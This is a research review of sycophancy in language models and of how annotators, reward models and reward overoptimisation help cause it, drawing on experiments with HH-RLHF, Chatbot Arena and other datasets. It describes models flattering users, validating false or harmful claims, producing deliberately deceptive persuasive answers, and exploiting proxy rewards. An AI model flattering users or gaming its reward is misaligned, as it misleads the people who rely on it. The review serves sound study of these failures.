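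Biased feedback and repeated mistakes both became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In an older 52-billion-parameter assistant with its own reward model, biased feedback and answers that followed the user's beliefs became more common, but repeated mistakes showed no clear trend.

Theory allows for mixed results like these, since the best-of-N and reinforcement learning tests used different starting models and prompts.

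Before each conversation, the researchers also added a short exchange in which the user asked for an honest answer and the assistant agreed to give one. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. Such answers had therefore been available, but the reward model had ranked them lower without the added exchange.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed as well. They argued that training would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained. This is better evidence that preference training failed to remove existing sycophancy than that preference training first caused it.

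### Persuasive answers to mistaken users

The annotators may still have preferred the truth, and the reward model may have learned their preferences incorrectly. To test this, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They grouped the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. An easy one is that sound can travel through a vacuum, and a hard one is that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

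The researchers compared three kinds of answer. Bare corrections only expressed disagreement, for example "I don't think that's right." Explained corrections refuted the misconception in a paragraph. Sycophantic answers argued for it in a paragraph written by a language model that had been told to deceive people subtly. The researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and used another reward model to pick the best.

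The Claude 2 reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement. A single dismissive sentence is a poor answer even when it is true, and a reward model that scores detailed answers higher would give much the same result. The 45% figure is more informative because both answers were full paragraphs, although the sycophantic one had an advantage as the best of thousands.

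Human annotators compared the sycophantic answers only with the explained corrections. Five annotators judged each pair without looking anything up, making 1,330 judgements in total. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These annotators did not necessarily hold the misconceptions and had no reason to feel flattered, so when they chose a sycophantic answer, they had presumably found a false argument convincing. A reward model would still learn from that mistake. Fact-checking might have prevented the mistake, but the researchers had ruled it out to see how well people judge subjects they don't know.

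The researchers used best-of-N selection to choose from 4,096 attempts at a sycophantic answer per prompt, some of which happened to refute the misconception. For about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, none of the attempts was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer for about 75%, so for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions it did so even though a truthful answer was available. Selection still made the answers more truthful overall.

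### Separating justified agreement from sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed the main weakness of the earlier regression by considering whether the user deserved agreement. They define sycophancy as validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that should be corrected, qualified or resisted. In one of their examples, a tenant plans to use several accounts to ruin the online ratings of a landlord who ignored black mould. Sympathy about the mould is appropriate, but an answer that goes along with the plan is sycophantic.

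The researchers studied three datasets. HH-RLHF contains the choices of paid annotators who judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from a public website where users choose between answers from two models, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

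A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then labelled each claim as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It also rated each answer's agreeableness from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Gap in points | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Comparisons |
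|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The gaps varied with the kind of claim the user made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
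| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

For moral claims in HH-RLHF, annotators favoured agreement much less when the claim was invalid than when it was contested. In Chatbot Arena, annotators favoured agreement more when the moral claim was invalid, and the gap for invalid moral claims is the largest reported for that dataset. The conclusion that annotators mostly reward appropriate agreement therefore fits HH-RLHF much better than Chatbot Arena.

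Some of these figures may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. A sample that small would have a margin of error well over 10 points.

Annotators also favoured agreement more when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation. When a user with an invalid claim invited criticism, Chatbot Arena voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer (a gap of −3.5).

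### How weak is the preference?

If we leave out ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A tie is a comparison in which the two answers were equally agreeable, so it doesn't show whether the annotator likes agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues nevertheless give the large number of ties as one reason for describing the overall preference for agreement as weak.

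The same applies to inappropriate agreement, where the reported gaps are only 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, only the chosen answer showed inappropriate agreement in 8.8% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 6.4%. So when just one of the two answers showed it, annotators chose that answer 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

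A preference of 55% or 58% is modest, but optimisation can turn a modest majority in the comparisons into a strong tendency in the model, so the effect on a trained model could still be large. It could also be small, because the researchers did not adjust for other differences between the answers. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually came from different models, so a more agreeable answer could also have been better in other ways.

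Annotators also penalised unjustified disagreement, meaning a strong challenge to a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, when only one answer contained such a challenge, voters chose the other answer 74% of the time. This preference is sensible, but the researchers point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. It is impossible to tell from the comparisons whether a reward model learns to penalise only unjustified disagreement or to reward agreement in general.

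The labels are another source of uncertainty. The researchers tested a similar grading procedure on 299 answers that three of them had labelled by hand, and it matched the majority on 92%. In all 24 errors, it wrongly marked an answer as inappropriate agreement. With two other language models as graders, the overall gaps stayed positive in every dataset. But any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random labelling errors tend to make a real association look smaller, so this disagreement is a further reason not to treat a small gap as zero.

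### Comfort and hedging

Many requests for advice contain no claim that a grader could check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers these requests with a definition of sycophancy based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. Under this definition, an answer is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face, which it might do by validating the user's feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing of a problem without question.

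The researchers compared chosen and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, and in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o labelled the answers. These are the shares of answers with each feature:

| Feature | Advice, chosen | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
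| Indirect | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences are statistically significant for validation and indirectness but not for framing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. The evidence supports this for the first two features, but the differences are small and the researchers did not adjust for other qualities of the answers.

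They also found that, on open-ended requests for advice, 11 models validated the user's feelings in 72% of answers on average, compared with 22% for human advisers. A five-point difference between chosen and rejected answers could explain this gap only if optimisation greatly amplified it. Otherwise, other parts of training must have contributed.

It is also unclear how much of this is annotator bias. Validating someone's feelings can be kind and appropriate, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and indirect language sometimes honestly expresses uncertainty, which OpenAI had told InstructGPT's annotators to reward. Comparing chosen and rejected answers doesn't show whether comfort helped the user or whether the user needed to hear something unwelcome.

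### Why the studies reach different conclusions

All three teams analysed HH-RLHF, so we can compare their results on the same source of data:

| Study | Feature of the answer | Result in HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Matches the user's preferences, biases and beliefs | Among the best predictors of a win; no feature adds more than about 6 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Is indirect | 47% of chosen and 41% of rejected answers |
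| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Is more agreeable than the alternative | Chosen in 59% of comparisons without ties |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Is the only one with inappropriate agreement | Chosen in 58% of such comparisons |

The results are compatible. Each team found a modest association between an answer being chosen and some form of agreement or deference, and they disagree mainly about what to call it. Sharma's team counted any match with the user's views, including justified ones, and Cheng's counted comfort and tact. Bhattacharjee's team asked whether the user deserved agreement, which comes closest to testing for annotator bias, and still found a small excess of inappropriate agreement among the chosen answers.

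The differences between datasets are harder to explain. Chatbot Arena voters have usually written the prompt themselves, may well believe the claim in it, and pick the answer they like. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy grows when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. HH-RLHF's annotators judged helpfulness in the role of the user, and Community Alignment's may have paid more attention to differences in values.

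However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and users, so the comparison is not a controlled test of any of these explanations. Language does not seem to explain Community Alignment's small gap, since it was also small (+0.7) among the English comparisons. False claims did sway some of that dataset's annotators, as the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1 among those in the United States.

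Annotators' instructions also affect whether a preference counts as bias. Chatbot Arena voters are not told to put truth first and are entitled to vote for whichever response they like. A developer who trains on those votes has chosen to optimise for what users like.

### Agreement in written criteria

Developers can also reward agreement without human annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with AI judges that scored answers against rubrics. From a list of about 3,600 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another language model wrote a rubric for each value and one for its opposite. The instructions for writing them did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position".

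The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with each rubric. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. After 1,000 steps, models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rate was higher in the model trained to express the value than in the one trained on its opposite, and the gap grew steadily during training.

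An effect of three points is small, especially since the researchers had searched for values likely to produce one. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment is still useful because it measures how a criterion affects the trained model's behaviour, which their analysis of human comparisons does not. It also means that a sycophantic model isn't proof of biased annotators, since a developer's description of a good answer can have a similar effect.

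A model's behaviour can also change without further training. The same researchers gave 14 models a short profile of the user immediately before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average.

### Changing the data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from more representative groups of annotators and auditing the data before training. The audit would sort comparisons by the validity of the user's claim, its subject and the user's openness to criticism, and measure how strongly annotators favoured agreement in each category. Developers would then reweight the data so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. The researchers did not test this by training a model on reweighted data.

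Validity labels would provide outside evidence about whether the more agreeable answer deserved to win, but deciding how to weight the labelled comparisons is hard. Giving more weight to Chatbot Arena's comparisons about invalid moral claims would increase the pressure to agree, because voters favoured agreement in these cases. Giving them less weight would reduce that pressure but leave the reward model with less information about them. A developer could instead give more weight to the comparisons in which voters chose the correction, but this would in effect overrule the majority of voters and require a grader that can tell which claims are invalid.

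Reweighting also can't help where both answers flatter the user. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding high-quality answers that are polite and truthful but not sycophantic. This would give annotators an alternative to flattery and make a reward model less likely to score agreement as good writing.

They also tested how much a model changes when researchers design the comparisons. They paired model answers to requests for advice and marked the validating answer as preferred only if a human adviser had also validated the user. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with DPO. Before training, the model validated users 59 points more often than human advisers did. Afterwards, it validated them 12 points less often than the advisers did. Similar training on pairs in which only one answer accepted the user's framing had almost no effect, and the model still accepted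 the framing about 30 points more often than human advisers did.

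## Experiments and surveys with annotators

When annotators choose confident answers, they may like the tone, or the answers may simply be better. Recorded choices can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers can test the effect of tone by changing only the tone of an answer and randomly assigning which version each annotator sees. In practice it is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others, so the value of an experiment depends on how close it comes to isolating that feature.

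### Confidence and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects which errors annotators notice. It used models of that time, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, so the models' error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the findings about annotators may have lasted better.

The first experiment examined what a single quality score captures. Models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 using their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's own text lowered it much less. The analysis could only include errors that the first group noticed.

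The researchers also included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rated these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the annotators were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the genuine ones, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick impression of an answer and let that impression influence how they judge the rest of its qualities.

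For the experiment on tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use technical or simple language. Annotators checked 1,500 answers for errors. The researchers then checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style of answer | According to annotators | According to the researchers |
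|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Authoritative answers contained about twice as many errors as uncertain ones, but annotators reported only a third as many errors in them. Annotators reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in uncertain answers, and at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative answers. Technical language had little effect on how many errors annotators reported.

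The models wrote a new answer in each style, so the experiment did not hold content fixed. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own checks are therefore needed to show how much the true error rate changed. But the checks covered only about 60 answers per style, so the 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly 14 and 6 faulty answers. The researchers also concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

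Hosking's annotators were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. In the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, annotators judged the answers without looking anything up, which might have been why false arguments persuaded them. Hosking's results suggest that allowing annotators to check facts is not enough. Checking takes effort, and annotators have little reason to check an answer that sounds confident.

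More assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that annotators reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident. Answers from models instructed to sound uncertain got the worst ratings, but that instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower the ratings by itself. Unlike Hosking's annotators, InstructGPT's had instructions to reward admissions of uncertainty. Whether annotators are biased towards or against confident answers may therefore depend on what they are told to value.

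Asking annotators to make specific checks may help their overall scores reflect an answer's errors. When annotators looked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores correlated more strongly with the errors than did the scores of people who rated only quality. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because a person who dislikes an answer may both mark more errors and give it a lower score.

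### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They varied the verdict of an answer and tried to keep its style the same.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a critical one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that GPT-4o produced the critical replies by rewriting its supportive ones in the same style, using the arguments of a human commenter who had found the person at fault.

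In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a model. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

All participants then rated the reply and their own position on scales from 1 to 7. These are the estimated effects of receiving the supportive reply instead of the critical one, in points:

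| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People thought the supportive replies were better, trusted their source more and were more willing to come back with similar questions. The replies also changed what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

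This preference is modest. The published confidence interval for the live chats implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of the supportive model would beat a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When answers differed in agreeableness, annotators in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one at about the same rate. The match could be a coincidence, since Cheng's participants each saw only one model rather than choosing between two.

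The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, so the results may reflect people's dislike of being condemned more than their liking for being supported. The researchers say they left out a neutral reply because people often read one as approval.

The preference is also easier to call a bias in the imagined disputes, where the supportive reply contradicted the forum's verdict. For the live chats, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who had been right, so some participants may have deserved the support.

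Shapira and colleagues conjectured that sycophancy would decrease if the people judging the answers hadn't written the prompts. Cheng's results give some reason to doubt this. People who only imagined being in a dispute still rated the supportive reply higher, and the estimated effect was larger than for people discussing their own conflicts. The experiments differed in other ways, so this isn't a direct test. But HH-RLHF's annotators also judged answers in the role of the user, and taking that role may be enough to make supportive answers attractive.

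Making the reply sound warm or machine-like did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were right or how willing they were to make amends. Participants thought better of the reply when told that a human had written it, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much when it was labelled as AI. Participants often described the supportive model as objective or fair.

These participants were not told to put accuracy first, so their ratings are a better guide to feedback from ordinary users than to the work of trained annotators. They show why even sincere feedback from users can be a poor training target. Users rate advice before seeing the results of following it, so they may give high ratings to advice that makes a conflict harder to resolve.

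### Answers without a settled preference

Both sets of experiments assume that people have a view of an answer, which the answer's tone or verdict can then influence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators sometimes have no settled preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine annotators' judgements.

The argument comes from research on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival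 rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They sort annotators' responses into four categories, and illustrate them with scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same answer on different occasions:

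- A non-attitude is a response from someone with no real preference. One annotator scored a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.
- A constructed preference depends on which consideration comes to mind. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.
- A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as inattention. One annotator gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.
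- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, though it may still be somewhat unstable. One annotator scored a reply agreeing with a political opinion 63 and 85.

The categories need different remedies. A developer should discard non-attitudes, but a constructed preference still contains some information. If an annotator chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, for instance, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for it. But the choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the question.

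The examples come from PRISM, a dataset released by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, in which people rated language models' replies in conversation. Ghafouri's team found 44 cases where a person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as an unstable genuine preference. These labels are interpretations. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they saw no basis for a preference about its content, which helps explain why they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category.

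It is harder to say how common the problem is. The main analysis of PRISM found scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%). A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives a figure of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, so annotators may have noticed real differences between the replies in some of the other 71.

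The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. Its annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers found three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, with 281 sets of ratings. The annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in other technical terms. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt worse than the other, and annotators clearly contradicted them 7.9% of the time.

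Three pairs are too few to estimate how often wording affects judgements of harm in general, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Still, a gap of more than 30 points is hard to dismiss as accidental error. The researchers argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies varied with the content and wording of the prompts and remained among annotators who had passed attention checks.

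Both datasets contain ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator who rates two answers 60 and 80 one day and 40 and 60 the next has shifted both ratings by 20 points but would choose the same answer both times. Ziegler and colleagues had abandoned ratings in 2019 partly because of such drift. The results therefore probably overstate how inconsistent comparisons are, at least when one answer is clearly better.

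### Filtering annotators, and what it removes

Random inconsistency mostly makes a reward model's job harder, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms also pushes the results in one direction. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random samples of that annotator's ratings.

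A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of their ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts on average 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated a small annotation project. For each prompt they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether a majority had rated its harm above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

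The 18.6% figure warrants caution. The appendix reports that labels flipped for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Some labels would also flip if the researchers removed half the annotators at random, because opinion on borderline prompts is almost evenly split. They don't report how many, so it's unclear how many of the flips are due to annotators' inconsistency.

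A deeper problem is that the ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary between different prompts on one theme, not whether the person would rate the same prompt the same way again. Two of the PluriHarms prompts ask for stories about children mistreating a cat, one much more graphic than the other. An annotator who rates them 30 and 90 adds more to the ratio than one who rates both 95, but may be drawing a distinction that the other ignores.

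Filtering could therefore remove a real minority view, because the annotators it removes are on average more permissive, and some of them may sincerely and consistently believe that fewer prompts are harmful. A developer who dropped them would make the harm labels stricter while believing that this only reduced noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their framework is meant to keep people who consistently disagree with the majority. They also tested whether demographic, political and psychological traits predicted inconsistency, and found that these explained little or none of it, so the filter shouldn't disproportionately exclude any group they measured. They suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight as an alternative to excluding them, and concede that strict thresholds may discard valid judgements.

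These replies don't settle the matter, because people with a permissive view of harm needn't share an age, income or political party. The best test would be to show annotators the same prompts again some weeks later. If the permissive ratings stayed the same, removing them would mean overruling a minority. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model.

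Repeating items is cheap enough to do routinely. Ghafouri's team suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that annotators without a preference don't have to invent one.

Repeated items could also help test whether stress or distress at work changes which answers annotators reward, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, from September 2026, suggests it may. For example, someone who has been labelling disturbing material might judge emotional conversations differently afterwards. The paper sets out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but nobody has yet shown the effect. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, and datasets rarely record workload or breaks.

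### How far groups differ

Comparisons between groups of annotators have to allow for this variation within individuals. Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a group's average, but different readings of the criteria don't. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If annotators in two countries read the criteria differently, their ratings will differ even if they want the same things from an assistant. Having annotators rate the same items again can't detect this, because each person may apply their own reading consistently.

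An overall figure can hide differences between countries. In Community Alignment, annotators as a whole slightly preferred responses that agreed with the user, but American annotators had a much stronger preference for agreement when the user had made a false factual claim.

In Cheng's experiments, by contrast, the strength of participants' preference for supportive replies did not vary significantly with their demographic traits, personality or attitudes to AI. All participants lived in the United States and were fluent in English, so the experiments did not test whether this holds in other cultures.

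In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models score African American Language, also known as African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 test comparisons written mainly in mainstream American English and translated the prompts and both answers into African American Language, using rules that speakers had helped to validate. They then ran 17 reward models on both versions.

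All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but scored the refusal lower when the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

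All 17 reward models also scored mainstream answers higher than the translated versions. This suggests a strong bias against the dialect, although the translation rules may have produced unnatural text. In an earlier validation of some of the rules, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated translated posts 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. This test was also imperfect, because the texts came without prompts, which reward models normally need.

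The loss of accuracy is better established than a general tendency to score the dialect lower. Neither result shows that annotators were biased. A reward model may do worse on African American Language because little of it appears in the preference comparisons or in the base model's training text. Annotators' attitudes could also contribute. Mire and colleagues cite earlier work on toxicity labelling, in which tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled offensive. Measuring that contribution would require annotators to judge both versions of the same answers.

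### What broader recruitment can fix

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that more varied annotators would make models more reliable as well as fairer, because people in different social positions notice different mistakes. Their example is the study of primates, where researchers had explained social hierarchies mainly by the behaviour of males, and the active role of females became apparent only after more women entered the field. They add that individual annotators need not be balanced, since combining their views can produce balance.

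This argument is strongest where some annotators know things that others don't. Speakers of African American Language can tell whether an answer fits the meaning of a request in that dialect, and people who live in a country are more likely to spot a mistake about its laws or customs. InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors could not have covered many such subjects. Recruiting more widely is also the natural remedy when a bias is specific to one group, as American annotators' preference for answers that agree with false claims may be.

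A more varied sample of annotators helps much less with biases that most people share. It won't remove a preference for supportive advice if people of every background have that preference, and adding more people who overlook errors in confident answers won't uncover those errors. Hosking and colleagues suggest training and rewarding a regular pool of annotators, and expert checks are another option.

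New recruits may also have little influence on a single reward score if they are a small minority of annotators. Developers who recruit them for their particular knowledge would need to give their judgements extra weight on the relevant prompts, or train the reward model to take account of who is asking.

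## Experiments that optimise against a preference reward

An annotator bias affects the finished model only if the reward model learns it and training then reinforces it. Researchers can test the effect of training by fixing a reward, optimising a policy against it to different degrees, and measuring something the reward was meant to track. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting a difference between the two. Sharma and colleagues used this design in their best-of-N test with the Claude 2 reward model, as did Shapira and colleagues in their test of whether reward gaps predict sycophancy.

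The hard part of these experiments is finding a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward. The best-known ones, from 2022 to 2024, used a larger reward model, the length of the answers and an answer key. Researchers have since extended all of them and found serious errors in one.

### A reward model in place of people

Asking people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation would take a huge number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher score from this "gold" reward model was always labelled as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked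 the policies' gold scores.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. For best-of-N, the results fitted

gold score = d(a − b × d),

and for reinforcement learning they fitted

gold score = d(a − b × log d).

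The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. With a larger b, overoptimisation sets in sooner. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching the peak takes about 150 draws. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

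Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the results would have been.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

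Larger reward models could be optimised further before performance fell. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* was about the same for every size of reward model, but *b* shrank as the reward model grew, so the peak came later and was higher. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times gave none.

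In this setup, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. It is what theory would predict, though, since the penalty restrains good and bad changes alike.

An experiment with a synthetic judge can't measure the effect of annotator bias. InstructGPT's annotators produced the rankings used to train the gold model, so if they overrated long answers, the gold model probably does too, and a policy that learned to ramble would seem to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture a mismatch between annotators' labels and what people really want. The fall in the gold score therefore measures only the harm from learning preferences imperfectly. The gold model is also perfectly consistent, unlike real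 annotators.

Gao and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimisation into k rounds, each with fresh comparisons and a new reward model, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, but not the biases of the annotators who supply them.

### More comparisons and more accurate judges

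Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a simple formula for the effect of more data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew roughly as √(log M).

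They also derive an upper limit on the improvement over the starting model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and a policy can do no better than to give the best relevant one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random draws improves only in proportion to √(log n). Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 25%. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M, since a policy that moves further than the data can support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

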